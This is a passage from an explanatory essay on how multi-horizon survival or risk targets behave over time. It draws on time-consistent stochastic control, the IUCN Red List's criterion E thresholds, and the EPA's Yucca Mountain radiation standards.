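Early targets can also keep people in danger for longer, and the extra danger falls mostly on later people. In the example, both paths carry a 4.9% risk over the first fifty years, but on the fast path that risk comes sooner. As a result, the fast path loses an average of about five months of catastrophe-free time in those fifty years, then gains about a year and a half in the next fifty. Over the whole century, it has 96.3 expected catastrophe-free years, compared with 95.2 at the original speed.

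Anyone who reaches year 50 faces a further 4.9% risk on the original path and none on the fast one. Many of these people are not yet born, so they can't object to a ten-year cap that rules out the fast path. In the example, only the hundred-year cap includes the risk they would face.

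## What happens to a target as time passes?

A target of "95% survival over 100 years" doesn't specify how it applies to people who reach year 50 and have to make their own decisions about risk. The 100 years could end on the original date or always run from the current date, and someone could check the plan once or every year.

### Three readings of one target

The hazard budget for 95% survival is 0.0513, and the cumulative hazard between year a and a later year b is H(b) − H(a). The three readings then become:

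| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fixed date, judged once from today | H(100) ≤ 0.0513 |
| Fixed date, judged again after each year survived | H(100) − H(a) ≤ 0.0513, for a = 0, 1, 2, … 99 |
| Rolling century | H(a + 100) − H(a) ≤ 0.0513, for a = 0, 1, 2, … without end |

Rechecking a fixed-date target adds nothing if the plan and the estimates of danger never change, because the hazard left between year a and year 100 is never more than the total. The yearly check matters only because a check in year 30 uses the plan in force then and whatever people have learned by that time.

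A target with a fixed end date offers less protection as that date approaches. Suppose the target limits risk to 5% over a century, and ninety-nine years pass without any risk. A planner can then take a 5% gamble in the last year and still comply, although people alive at the time face a century's worth of permitted risk in one year. Reassessing the risk in year 99 doesn't help, because the same 5% limit now covers a single year. If a new fixed century starts when the old one ends, the planner can take another 5% gamble on its first day, for a combined risk of 9.75%.

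A rolling target rules out the second gamble until a hundred years after the first. It still permits the first gamble if every hundred-year period that includes it is otherwise free of risk.

It also permits a lot of risk in the long run. A thousand years contain ten successive centuries, each with its own budget, so the guaranteed chance of surviving them all is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. Guaranteeing a 95% chance over the thousand years would require at least about 99.5% for each century.

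### A promise repeated every year

The rushed plan, with a 4% risk in its first year and 0.01% a year afterwards, stays within the 5% cap. If, a year later, the planner adopts the same plan again instead of continuing at 0.01%, the first year of the new plan carries another 4% risk. The new plan also stays within the cap, and so does the next one if the planner repeats this.

After twenty such years, the chance of having survived is 0.96 to the power of 20, or 44%, even though every plan complied when the planner made it. If the planner had kept to the first plan, the chance would have been 95.8%.

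The actual risk since the start reaches 7.8% by the end of the second year, which exceeds the cap. Checking only the current plan doesn't reveal this, because it leaves out the risk from what the planner has already done.

The plan immediately fails a one-year survival condition of 99.9%. Applying that condition every year keeps survival over twenty years at 98% or more, whatever the planner promises about later years. The table shows the worst case that each condition of the 1/10/100 target allows by itself if, every year, a planner takes all the permitted risk and promises to take none in later years.

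| Condition, applied afresh each year | Risk taken each year | Survival after 20 years | Survival after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% over 100 years | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% over 10 years | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% over 1 year | 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

The one-year condition does best because the planner can't meet it with promises about later years, and the year it covers is over by the next check. This protection depends on how often the planner can revise the plan. If the planner could start a new one-year plan every month, and took a 0.1% risk each time, survival over twenty years would drop to 79%.

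The one-year condition still can't replace the hundred-year one, because it gives only about a 90% chance of surviving the century. It also rules out some plans that would meet the hundred-year condition, such as taking a single dangerous step to end a longer danger.

### Why a sincere planner changes course

The planner in this example may sincerely promise to avoid risk later, yet have no reason to keep that promise when the time comes. Suppose the risky project is valuable enough that the best plan the cap allows is a 4% risk now, followed by safety. A year later, the planner faces nearly the same choice under the same cap, and so has the same reason to take another 4% risk.

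Economists and control theorists call this a failure of time consistency, or dynamic consistency. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) defines a series of decision problems as consistent if the strategy that is best at the start remains best whenever the planner solves the problem again.

Many problems without a probability constraint are consistent. The planner can solve them by dynamic programming, which means finding the best decision for every possible state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. The best decision in each state doesn't depend on how the planner got there, so the planner has no reason to change it on reaching that state.

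Carpentier and colleagues show that this fails when the target is a minimum probability of success at the final date. The probability is an average over all possible futures, so the risk a planner may take in one of them depends on the risk in the others. Later, most of those futures are no longer possible, and applying the same minimum to those that remain is a different requirement. Carpentier and colleagues call keeping the minimum unchanged a "naive" modelling choice.

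Their result also covers survival throughout a period. They add a variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 if a condition fails at any date. Its expected value at the end is the probability that the condition held throughout.

In the 4% example, the unchanged cap becomes too loose. An unchanged cap can also become too strict, as in an example by Haviv that Chow and Pavone (2015) discuss in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*. Someone has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and then either squanders or saves. They want as much satisfaction as possible, with at most a 30% chance of bankruptcy.

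| Outcome | If they squander | If they save |
|---|---|---|
| Win | satisfaction 50, bankruptcy 100% | satisfaction 30, bankruptcy 5% |
| Lose | satisfaction 20, bankruptcy 40% | satisfaction 10, bankruptcy 20% |

Before the draw, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its expected satisfaction is 14, compared with 12 for always saving, and its chance of bankruptcy is (0.1 × 100%) + (0.9 × 20%), or 28%. That is below the 30% limit only because a win is unlikely. If the person wins and applies the limit again, they have to save, because squandering would make bankruptcy certain.

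A rule made of one-step conditions is less prone to such reversals. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) cites a proof that any time-consistent risk measure can be built by compounding one-step-ahead assessments over time.

### Carrying the budget forward

The remedy for the 4% example is to keep a running account. If a plan has used a cumulative hazard of H(a) by year a, the remaining budget is

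0.0513 − H(a).

Equivalently, the survival requirement for the remaining years rises from 0.95 to 0.95/S(a). After one year at 4%, it is 0.95/0.96, or 98.96%, so the further risk by year 100 can be at most 1.04%. The promised 0.01% a year totals 0.99% over the remaining 99 years, which is within this limit, but a second year at 4% would exceed it.

The state, meaning the information the planner uses to make each decision, has to include the remaining budget. Two planners may face the same dangers and options in year 2 even though one has used 4% and the other nothing. A rule that considers only their current situation would lead both to the same decision. Milosevic and colleagues, whose constraint averages survival over a random horizon, acknowledge that their method can't reproduce an exact remaining budget unless the state includes the costs so far. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou include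 the budget in the state when it is a budget of money, but they treat limits on the probability of failure as softer constraints, which need to hold only on average or with some probability.

In 2010, Carpentier and colleagues restored consistency by adding the whole probability distribution of the system's condition to the state, which they admitted was too much to compute in practice. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) replaces the distribution with one extra number for each constraint, the level the plan must still achieve. This number may rise or fall with new information, provided that its average doesn't change.

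Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The survival account is a simple case. After the first 4% risk, the requirement is 98.96% in the 96% of futures that survive and zero in the 4% that don't, which averages 95%. *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (2013) also uses a martingale to control systems with a limited probability of failure, and interprets its value as the current tolerance for risk.

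For the lottery, Chow and Pavone call the number "risk-to-go". An allowance of 100% after a win and 22% after a loss averages 30%, so the winner may squander as planned. (Their own solution is to save in both cases, but this appears to be a slip, since squandering after a win meets their constraint and gives more satisfaction.)

Carpentier and colleagues tested the extra number on a simulated dam. The operator sells water for electricity generation over twelve periods and must have a 90% probability of finishing with at least 10 units in the reservoir. One method set a fixed penalty for missing the target and adjusted it until the probability met the requirement. When the reservoir started with 10 units, this method reached the target in 90.3% of 10,000 simulated runs. When the team applied the same decision rules from period 3 with only 5 units, the figure dropped to 83.3%.

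The method with the extra number achieved 90.2% reliability from the same low starting point, because its rules cover every combination of water level and required probability. The extra reliability reduced revenue from that point on by about 5%.

A fixed penalty per percentage point of risk failed because the right penalty depends on the starting point, but it is easier to calculate with. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) shows that ordinary dynamic programming works if averaging the penalties gives the same result as penalizing the average. A fixed penalty per percentage point meets this condition, but a hard limit on risk over a whole mission does not.

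### A rule for changing plans

Planners often have good reasons to revise a plan, so a rule that simply held them to the first one would waste what they learn. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, propose a test for each revision, for missions with a fixed end date. The planner works out the chance of completing the mission from the present state under the old plan. The new plan must keep at least a share γ of that chance, where γ is at most 1. If the original plan had a survival probability of S₀, the probability over the whole mission is then at least

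S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × γ₃ × …

with one factor for each revision.

Anyone who survives the first year of the first rushed plan has a 99.0% chance of reaching year 100. Switching then to a plan that takes another 4% risk lowers that chance to 95.1%, which is 96% of its previous value. The original plan had a 95.05% survival probability, so all the revisions together must keep at least 99.94% of that probability to stay above 95%. The second gamble therefore fails the test.

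This rule always leaves the planner an option, because keeping the old plan always satisfies it. That holds even if bad luck has made the old plan's prospects much worse. Wang and Gros stress that meeting a target at the start does not guarantee any particular chance of survival later. For example, a society might meet a 95% survival target today and learn in year 30 that its remaining risk is 20%.

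*Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2025) objects to methods that fall back on the original guarantee in such cases. A low chance of a flat tyre, calculated before a journey, does not help a driver who already has one. When the real state makes the constraints impossible to meet, some of these methods use a predicted state instead. As a result, they may accept a state halfway through that they would have rejected at the start.

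Fiacchini and colleagues instead judge every plan from the measured state. If no plan can meet the constraints, they loosen the constraints and add a penalty to keep the loosening small. They prove that, on average, the need to loosen the constraints disappears over time, but they assume that a controller can steer the system back to normal. A society that discovers a lasting danger may be unable to return to normal. It can still follow the same general approach by aiming for the highest survival probability available when 95% is out of reach.

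### Should risk already survived count?

The flat tyre example suggests an argument against keeping an account of past risk at all. Two societies in year 50 could face the same dangers and have the same options, even though one took a 4% risk in its first year and survived, while the other took none. If past risk counts, the first society is forbidden some options that the second is allowed, although those options would have the same consequences for both from then on, and stricter limits can't undo the earlier risk.

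An account can also make compliance impossible. The early plan from the start of the comparison takes a 4.9% risk in its first year, which leaves room for only about 0.1% more over the next ninety-nine. If the society couldn't avoid a further risk of 0.01% a year, it would exceed its budget within eleven years. After that, no plan would meet the target, so the target couldn't help the society choose among plans.

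The main argument for counting past risk is that the original guarantee depends on it. Wang and Gros interpret their guarantee to mean that, over enough missions, the share that succeed will approach at least the required level. If a hundred societies each took a 4% risk every year and stopped counting each risk once they survived it, about 56 would be gone after twenty years. Each of the 44 survivors could say that its past risk no longer matters, but a rule that allowed this would have exposed all hundred to the danger. It would also encourage planners to gamble early, since those who survive get their risk budget back.

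Survival can justify a lower estimate of future risk. If the annual risk was 4%, the chance of surviving twenty years was 44%, whereas if it was close to zero, survival was almost certain. Surviving those years therefore favours the lower figure by a little over two to one. But a lower estimate for the years ahead doesn't restore the risk allowance the planner has already used, because that amount depended on the evidence available when the planner took the risk.

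Whether past risk should count depends on whom the target protects. It should count for a mission with an end date, or a promise to people alive at the start, because forgetting it breaks the promise. If the target is a standard owed to every generation, there is less reason to penalize people for their ancestors' gambles. A rolling target is a compromise if planners apply it to the risks already taken as well as to current plans. Each gamble then counts for a hundred years, so a planner who took a 4% risk in year 1 would have to wait until year 101 to take another.

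A planner who keeps an account of the risk budget and carries forward whatever is unused still has the whole budget after ninety-nine years without taking any risk. This is why the 5% gamble was allowed in the last year. Adding a one-year survival target of 99.9%, applied every year, would reduce the largest permitted gamble to 0.1%.

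## How do three extinction thresholds at three horizons work in the Red List?

The 1/10/100 target is an illustration, but conservation biologists have used real thresholds at three horizons since 1994. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a worldwide register of how close species are to extinction. Its three categories for threatened species, from highest to lowest risk, are Critically Endangered, Endangered and Vulnerable.

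A species qualifies for a category by meeting any one of five criteria, lettered A to E. Criteria A to D use symptoms such as a shrinking population or a small range, while criterion E uses an estimated probability of extinction in the wild. *IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2012) sets out the thresholds for criterion E.

| Category | Probability of extinction | Horizon | Equivalent constant hazard rate |
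|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | at least 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 6.9% a year |
| Endangered | at least 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer | 1.1% a year |
| Vulnerable | at least 10% | 100 years | 0.105% a year |

No horizon can exceed 100 years. A generation is the average age of the parents of newborn individuals, which is about a year for many insects and decades for some trees.

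The last column is for species with short generations. Each figure in it is the hazard budget divided by the number of years, as with the 1/10/100 target, so the figure for Critically Endangered is −ln(0.5)/10, or 0.0693.

Assessors can use any method that estimates the probability of extinction from the species' life history, habitat, threats and management. One method, population viability analysis, typically simulates the population many times, with random good and bad years, and counts the runs in which it dies out.

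### Ratings, not permissions

The 1/10/100 target separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, whereas the Red List thresholds only describe how much danger a species is in. A species with a 9% risk of extinction over a century falls just short of Vulnerable under criterion E, but that doesn't mean IUCN considers the risk acceptable. IUCN notes that a species may need conservation even if it isn't in a threatened category, and that the category alone isn't enough to decide which species to help first, because that also depends on costs and the chances of success.

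If nobody has estimated a species' extinction risk, assessors can't apply criterion E, so they use the other four criteria. A planner who has no risk estimate, by contrast, hasn't shown that a plan meets a survival target.

If the Red List's extinction thresholds were used as limits on permitted risk, the two shorter-term limits would be redundant. To stay out of all three categories under criterion E, a species with short generations needs a survival probability above 50% over ten years, above 80% over twenty and above 90% over a hundred. The required probability rises with the horizon, whereas it falls in the 1/10/100 target, so any species that meets the hundred-year condition also meets the other two.

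If criterion E were used as a rule about acceptable risk, it would therefore be a single-horizon cap of just under 10% over a century. The ten-year and twenty-year thresholds would only rank the species whose risk exceeds that cap. A species with a 50% chance of extinction within ten years has at least that chance within twenty years and within a hundred, so every Critically Endangered species also qualifies as Endangered and Vulnerable.

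### Where the thresholds came from

Until 1994, IUCN used qualitative descriptions of danger that dated from the 1960s. In *Assessing Extinction Threats* (1991), the biologists Georgina Mace and Russell Lande proposed replacing them with numerical criteria. According to *Background to IUCN's system for classifying threatened species* (2000), which IUCN prepared for a meeting on CITES, the international wildlife trade treaty, they defined three categories by probability of extinction, with higher probabilities over shorter times. They also offered simpler tests, based on population size and decline, that corresponded roughly to those probabilities.

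Mace and Lande had mainly vertebrates in mind. IUCN then broadened the system, and specialists tested a draft on more than 500 species, including orchids, damselflies and crocodiles. The version IUCN adopted in 1994 no longer defined each category by the probability of extinction, which became one of five ways to qualify. The CITES paper explains that it would have been difficult to show that the simpler tests matched the stated probabilities.

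IUCN (2024), in *Guidelines for Using the IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria*, warns readers not to infer criterion E's extinction probabilities from a listing under criteria A to D. For example, a plant can be listed as Critically Endangered because its range is tiny and shrinking, without any claim that it has a 50% chance of extinction within ten years.

Most listings use criteria A to D rather than criterion E. Gärdenfors (2000), in *Population Viability Analysis in the Classification of Threatened Species*, reported that this was true of nearly all assessments up to then, partly because assessors were unfamiliar with criterion E. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, found that assessors use criterion B most often and that its use is increasing. Criterion B covers species with small ranges that are also, for example,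 fragmented or in decline, and it doesn't require an estimate of population size.

The IUCN guidelines suggest several reasons why species tend to qualify under criteria A to D instead of E. Criterion E usually needs more data and analysis. A species also has four chances to meet one of the other criteria. If each of the four independently picked out 20% of species, together they would pick out 59%. Criteria A to D may also be more cautious, to make up for relying on partial information, though studies disagree about whether they are.

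### When all three horizons become a century

Criterion E's horizons lengthen with the species' generations until they reach the 100-year limit. The table gives the equivalent constant hazard rate in brackets.

| Generation length | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or less | 50% in 10 years (6.9% a year) | 20% in 20 years (1.1%) | 10% in 100 years (0.105%) |
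| 10 years | 50% in 30 years (2.3%) | 20% in 50 years (0.45%) | 10% in 100 years (0.105%) |
| 20 years | 50% in 60 years (1.2%) | 20% in 100 years (0.22%) | 10% in 100 years (0.105%) |
| 34 years or more | 50% in 100 years (0.69%) | 20% in 100 years (0.22%) | 10% in 100 years (0.105%) |

The Endangered horizon reaches 100 years when a species' generations are 20 years long, and the Critically Endangered horizon reaches 100 years when they are 33 years and four months long. For species with longer generations than that, all three categories use a 100-year horizon and differ only in their probability thresholds. Two such tree species, one with a 15% risk of extinction next year and the other with a 15% risk in year 99, are both Vulnerable, just as a single-horizon cap treats early and late risk alike.

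The Red List counts in generations because long-lived species can decline as fast as short-lived ones but recover more slowly. The IUCN guidelines make this argument for criterion A, which measures population decline over ten years or three generations. They describe the 100-year limit on projected declines as a practical one.

Under criterion E, the 100-year limit on time horizons can lower a long-lived species' threat rating. Suppose a tree has a generation length of 50 years and a constant 0.5% risk of extinction each year. Its chance of extinction over three generations, or 150 years, is 53%, which would make it Critically Endangered if there were no limit. Over 100 years the chance is 39%, so the tree is only Endangered.

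### Safe now, almost certain to vanish

Short generations can cause a larger error, as Oskar Kindvall and Ulf Gärdenfors point out in *Temporal Extrapolation of PVA Results in Relation to the IUCN Red List Criterion E* (2003), where PVA stands for population viability analysis. A species that is safe now but almost certain to die out within a century may qualify only as Vulnerable. Its risk over ten and twenty years is too low for the higher categories, so it meets only the 100-year threshold of 10%, even though its risk over that period is far higher.

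Under criterion E, a common, widespread beetle with a one-year generation is Vulnerable if it has a 95% chance of dying out in year 60 and faces no risk before or after. A second beetle with a 50% chance of dying out in the next ten years, and no risk afterwards, is Critically Endangered, although it is ten times as likely as the first to be alive at the end of the century.

The second beetle should arguably rank higher, since people have much less time to save it. But generation length can change the rating even when the danger and its date stay the same. If the first species' generations lasted 12 years, it would be Endangered, because five generations would reach year 60. If they lasted 20 years, it would be Critically Endangered, because three generations would reach that year.

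The other criteria may not correct the rating. Criterion A includes projected declines, but only over the next ten years for a species with one-year generations. The first beetle is too common and widespread for the criteria that require a small population or range. A rarer species with the same future might get a higher category under one of those criteria.

Reassessment helps because the horizons restart with each new assessment. IUCN requires assessors to move a species to a higher category without delay, whereas a move to a lower one must normally wait until the species has gone five years without meeting any of the higher category's criteria. If the first beetle were still as likely to die out in year 60, it would become Endangered in year 40 and Critically Endangered in year 50 under criterion E alone. Those ratings would come only twenty and ten years before the danger, which might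 be too late for slow remedies such as restoring a forest. IUCN says that people need to identify some threats, such as invasive species and diseases, particularly early because their effects are nearly irreversible.

### Reference lines across the century

Kindvall and Gärdenfors propose replacing the three thresholds with three reference lines, one for each category, that span the whole hundred years. Assessors would compare a species' rising probability of extinction with these lines instead of checking it at a single date for each category.

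The ratings would depend on the shape of the lines. One simple choice is to draw each line as the probability of extinction under a constant hazard rate, using the rates for species with short generations, so that each line passes through the existing threshold for its category.

| Probability of extinction by | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 60 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered line | 50% | 75% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
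| Endangered line | 10.6% | 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| Vulnerable line | 1.0% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| First beetle | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

The first beetle's extinction risk crosses the Endangered line in year 60, so its rating rises by one category today. The risk stays below the Critically Endangered line, which is so high by then that only a species almost certain to go extinct would cross it.

These lines are too strict in the early years. The Critically Endangered line is at 6.7% after one year, so a species whose only extinction risk is 7% this year would cross it. Under the present thresholds, that species isn't even Vulnerable. Starting each line at the category's existing horizon would avoid this. The Critically Endangered line would begin in year 10 and the Endangered line in year 20, while the Vulnerable line would become a single point in year 100. No species would get a lower rating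 than it does now, and the first beetle would still be Endangered.

Flat lines at 50%, 20% and 10% would make the first beetle Critically Endangered, but they would ignore when the risk occurs. The cumulative probability of extinction never falls over time, so flat lines are the same as checking only the risk at year 100. The second beetle would also be Critically Endangered, as would a third with a 50% risk in year 99. Choosing a slope between these two versions means deciding how much worse an early extinction is than a late one, or how much warning conservationists need.

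### Why the thresholds have stayed the same

IUCN has not incorporated the lines into its criteria. Akçakaya and colleagues report that the categories, criteria and thresholds have not changed since 2001, two years before Kindvall and Gärdenfors published their proposal. IUCN has updated the guidelines 16 times, but these only explain how to apply the thresholds.

The main reason for leaving the thresholds alone is to keep ratings comparable. By 2025 the Red List covered 172,620 species, 48,646 of them threatened. Governments use changes in the ratings to track the state of wildlife, and many countries base their own lists on the same criteria. If IUCN changed a threshold, a species could move to another category even though its extinction risk hadn't changed, which would make it harder to tell a real decline from a change in the rules.

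Akçakaya and colleagues, many of whom help run the Red List, set demanding conditions for any major change to it. A new measure must have both a causal and a statistical link to extinction within 10 to 100 years, and researchers must show the statistical link without using existing Red List ratings. The change must also reduce uncertainty or move some species to a higher category, be practical for most kinds of organism, and keep the overall level of risk in each category roughly the same. They know of no published proposal that meets all these conditions.

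The reference lines described above would meet at least one of them, because they would move some species to a higher category. They would probably also leave overall risk levels much as they are, since so few species qualify under criterion E. But the small number of qualifying species is also a reason to doubt that the lines are worth the trouble, because most species with delayed dangers have no estimate of extinction risk to compare with a line.

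Akçakaya and colleagues describe studies that simulated populations, including some under climate change, and applied the Red List criteria as the simulations ran. The species that eventually died out had met the criteria for being threatened long before. This is evidence that the system as a whole can detect delayed danger, but Kindvall and Gärdenfors's objection is about how high such a species then ranks.

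### Can later extinctions test a rating?

Akçakaya and colleagues explain why waiting to see which species die out doesn't work as a check on criterion E's probabilities. A listing can prompt people to protect the species, which lowers the risk that the listing described. If the species survives, the original estimate may have been wrong, or the protection may have succeeded.

Suppose assessors estimate that each of 100 species has a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and 20 die out. The estimate may have been correct, and protection may have saved 30 of the 50 species that would otherwise have disappeared. Or the risk may have been 20% from the start, and protection made no difference. Assessors can't tell which happened from the number of extinctions alone.

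For a single species, survival would say little even without protection, because a species with a 50% risk has an even chance of surviving.

Researchers can test the criteria without the effect of protection by applying them to the past. In one study that Akçakaya and colleagues cite, assessors rated pairs of related species, one extinct and one still alive, using only data from before the extinction and before any Red List existed. They placed the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, though different assessors often reached different ratings from the same evidence. Another study found that the criteria would have classed the passenger pigeon as threatened long before it disappeared from the wild at the end of the nineteenth century.

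Such tests are evidence that the Red List can tell species in serious danger from safer ones. Checking the 50% threshold itself would mean following a large group of unprotected species with that estimated risk and counting how many died out within the stated time. Conservationists could hardly justify leaving species unprotected to run this test.

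## What is left unprotected after the last horizon?

Criterion E of the Red List has no horizon longer than 100 years, so it doesn't classify a species as threatened if the species is safe for a century but certain to die out in year 101. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same problem on a much longer timescale at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the federal government planned to bury up to 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste.

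The EPA's standards for the site limit radiation doses rather than set a target probability of survival. The main standard limits the annual dose, in millirems, to an imaginary person living nearby whose habits, such as drinking local water, would expose them to more radiation than most of their neighbours. (The average American receives roughly 300 millirems a year from natural sources.) An annual dose limit works more like a hazard limit than a survival target, because a low dose in one year doesn't permit a higher one in the next.

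### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

*Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a judgment of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes how the first version of the standard came about. In 1992, Congress ordered the EPA to set standards "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that people might not face the highest radiation doses until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the waste was buried. It thought scientists could assess most of the site's geology over about a million years, and recommended judging the repository's safety at the time of greatest risk within that period. It found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years.

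The EPA's 2001 rule still set a limit only for the first 10,000 years, at 15 millirems a year. The Department of Energy, which would run the repository, had to calculate and publish the highest dose for later years, but no limit applied to it. The EPA argued that the climate and human behaviour were too uncertain over longer periods, that other waste programmes also used 10,000 years, and that a shorter period would focus attention on things engineers could control, such as the waste containers.

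One drawback of that focus is that containers that all failed in year 11,000 would have met the 2001 rule. This is another case of "design to life", with a design life of 10,000 years. Some later commenters on the standard argued that the rock at Yucca Mountain would let radioactive material through quickly, so only the containers and other engineered barriers could delay significant doses much beyond 10,000 years.

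Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and the court struck down the 10,000-year period, holding that the EPA had rejected the Academy's findings outright when the law required it to follow them. The judges added that the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from those findings and then adjusted them for policy reasons. As the EPA points out, the court did not find that the standards failed to protect people. The judgment is therefore little guide to how long a safety standard should last when no such law applies.

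### A looser limit for later generations

The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the original limit and added a second one.

| Time after disposal | Limit on annual dose | Chance of fatal cancer from one year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 millirems | about 1 in 116,000 |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirems | about 1 in 17,000 |
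| After 1 million years | none | no limit |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) added that standard to the licensing rules for the Yucca Mountain repository, which nobody has built. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the federal government had never before tried to regulate public health so far into the future. Separate limits on groundwater contamination still end after 10,000 years.

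The EPA first proposed 350 millirems for the later period, based on the difference in natural radiation between the area near the site and Colorado. Most commenters opposed the proposal, saying that it was far higher than any earlier standard and unfair to future generations, and that natural radiation was the wrong comparison. The final figure of 100 millirems is the limit international bodies recommend for the public. Critics objected that this limit covers a person's combined exposure from nearly all artificial sources, whereas the EPA allotted the full amount to one repository. The EPA replied that the other sources near Yucca Mountain were negligible.

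The EPA did not keep the limit at 15 millirems, mainly because uncertainty grows with time. The agency ran a simplified model of the repository, adjusted so that the average projected dose was exactly 15 millirems in year 10,000. By the time the projected dose peaked, the gap between the low and high projections (the 5th and 95th percentiles) had grown about a hundredfold. The EPA concluded that models could not reliably distinguish small differences in dose so far ahead. It also argued that containers can't last indefinitely, and that there is no agreement about what people today owe people hundreds of thousands of years from now.

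The model is good evidence that distant projections are unreliable, but that alone doesn't justify a looser limit. Regulators would compare the limit with the average of the projected doses, which already includes the very high ones, so raising the limit allows more expected harm. A stronger argument for loosening it is that a limit is little use if nobody can show whether a repository meets it. France instead applies 25 millirems a year as a strict limit for at least 10,000 years and keeps the same figure afterwards as a reference value, which relaxes the proof required without allowing later generations a higher dose.

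The 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years may add little to the later limit of 100 millirems. The EPA thought it might be impossible for the projected dose to exceed the first limit without later exceeding the second. It kept the early limit partly in case the containers failed sooner than expected.

Like the 10,000-year limit, the million-year limit does not restrict doses after it ends. The EPA chose a fixed date because nobody can know exactly how long the geology will remain stable, and an open-ended period would lead to long arguments about when the highest dose would occur. But the waste will still be radioactive after a million years. Based on the half-lives given in the judgment, about 96% of the repository's iodine-129 and more than 70% of its neptunium-237 would remain.

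### When is lasting survival possible?

Any target with a finite list of horizons leaves the time after the last one unprotected. If the 1/10/100 target also had a condition at year 1,000, a planner could still meet it while accepting a guaranteed catastrophe just after year 1,000, rather than just after year 100.

To cover all future time, let H(∞) be the cumulative hazard with no end date. The probability that the catastrophe never happens is then

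S(∞) = exp(−H(∞)).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the probability of surviving forever is above zero only if the cumulative hazard, H(∞), is finite. Roughly, this means the world has to keep getting safer. The hazard rate can still rise at times, if the later rises are small or brief enough to keep H(∞) finite.

A constant hazard rate fails this test however low it is, because it adds the same amount every year forever. A hazard rate that falls towards zero can fail too, if it falls too slowly. Compare two hazard rates that both start at c per year:

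- If h(t) = c/(1 + t), then H(t) = c × ln(1 + t), which grows without limit. The survival probability is (1 + t)^(−c), which tends to zero.
- If h(t) = c/(1 + t)², then H(t) = c × t/(1 + t), which never exceeds c. The survival probability tends to exp(−c).

The table shows both for c = 0.01, along with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year.

| Hazard rate | Survival to year 1 | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 10,000 | Survival to year 1 million | Survival forever |
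|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 36.8% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.01/(1 + t) | 99.3% | 95.5% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 0% |
| 0.01/(1 + t)² | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The middle row shows that a catastrophe that is certain in the long run can matter little in practice. With that hazard rate, the chance of survival stays above 50% for about 10³⁰ years, far longer than the present age of the universe. Conversely, a finite total hazard can still make lasting survival unlikely. If c were 5 in the last row, the chance of lasting survival would be only 0.7%. A useful target would therefore limit the total. For example, requiring a 95% chance of lasting survival means that H(∞) can be at most 0.0513.

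Small changes in how fast the hazard falls can also greatly change the chance of lasting survival. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology raises the hazard rate in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safety measures lower it in proportion to (1 + t)². The total hazard over all future time is finite if k is below 1. At k = 0.5 it is 2, which gives a 13.5% chance of lasting survival. At k = 1 the hazard rate is 1/(1 + t), so the total is infinite and the chance is zero.

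### Moving the last date

The simplest remedy is a later horizon, which can be enough if the danger is known to fade. The Academy's idea of testing a repository at its most dangerous moment suits an annual dose limit, because if the worst year complies, every other year does too. But a survival target also depends on the hazard that accumulates after the peak, so testing at the peak isn't enough. On the original-speed path in the earlier technology example, half of the century's hazard comes after the peak in year 50.

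A distant horizon also makes a target much stricter unless the required probability falls. A 95% chance of surviving a million years allows an average hazard of only about one in 20 million a year. Ord's best guess for natural extinction risk alone is about twenty times that, so meeting the target would also require reducing natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave these dangers out of their model. They cite an estimate that the natural extinction hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, but even a rate that low would eventually make extinction certain if it never fell.

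A rolling target has no last date, but it renews the same hazard budget every century, so the total hazard it allows over time has no limit. It does prevent a sudden rise in danger right after year 100, which may be the more urgent problem.

### What does a plan leave behind?

Another remedy is a condition on the state of the world at the last horizon. The chance of lasting survival is

S(∞) = S(100) × V,

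where V is the chance that anyone who reaches year 100 will never face the catastrophe afterwards. A target could set a minimum for each factor. If both had to be at least 95%, the chance of lasting survival would be at least 90.25%.

This would exclude the next-century plan, which takes no risk for a hundred years and then a 10% risk every year. That plan has a better chance than the steady plan of reaching year 100, but only about one chance in 38,000 of reaching year 200. If the steady plan keeps its hazard rate of about 0.05% a year, it has a 90% chance of reaching year 200.

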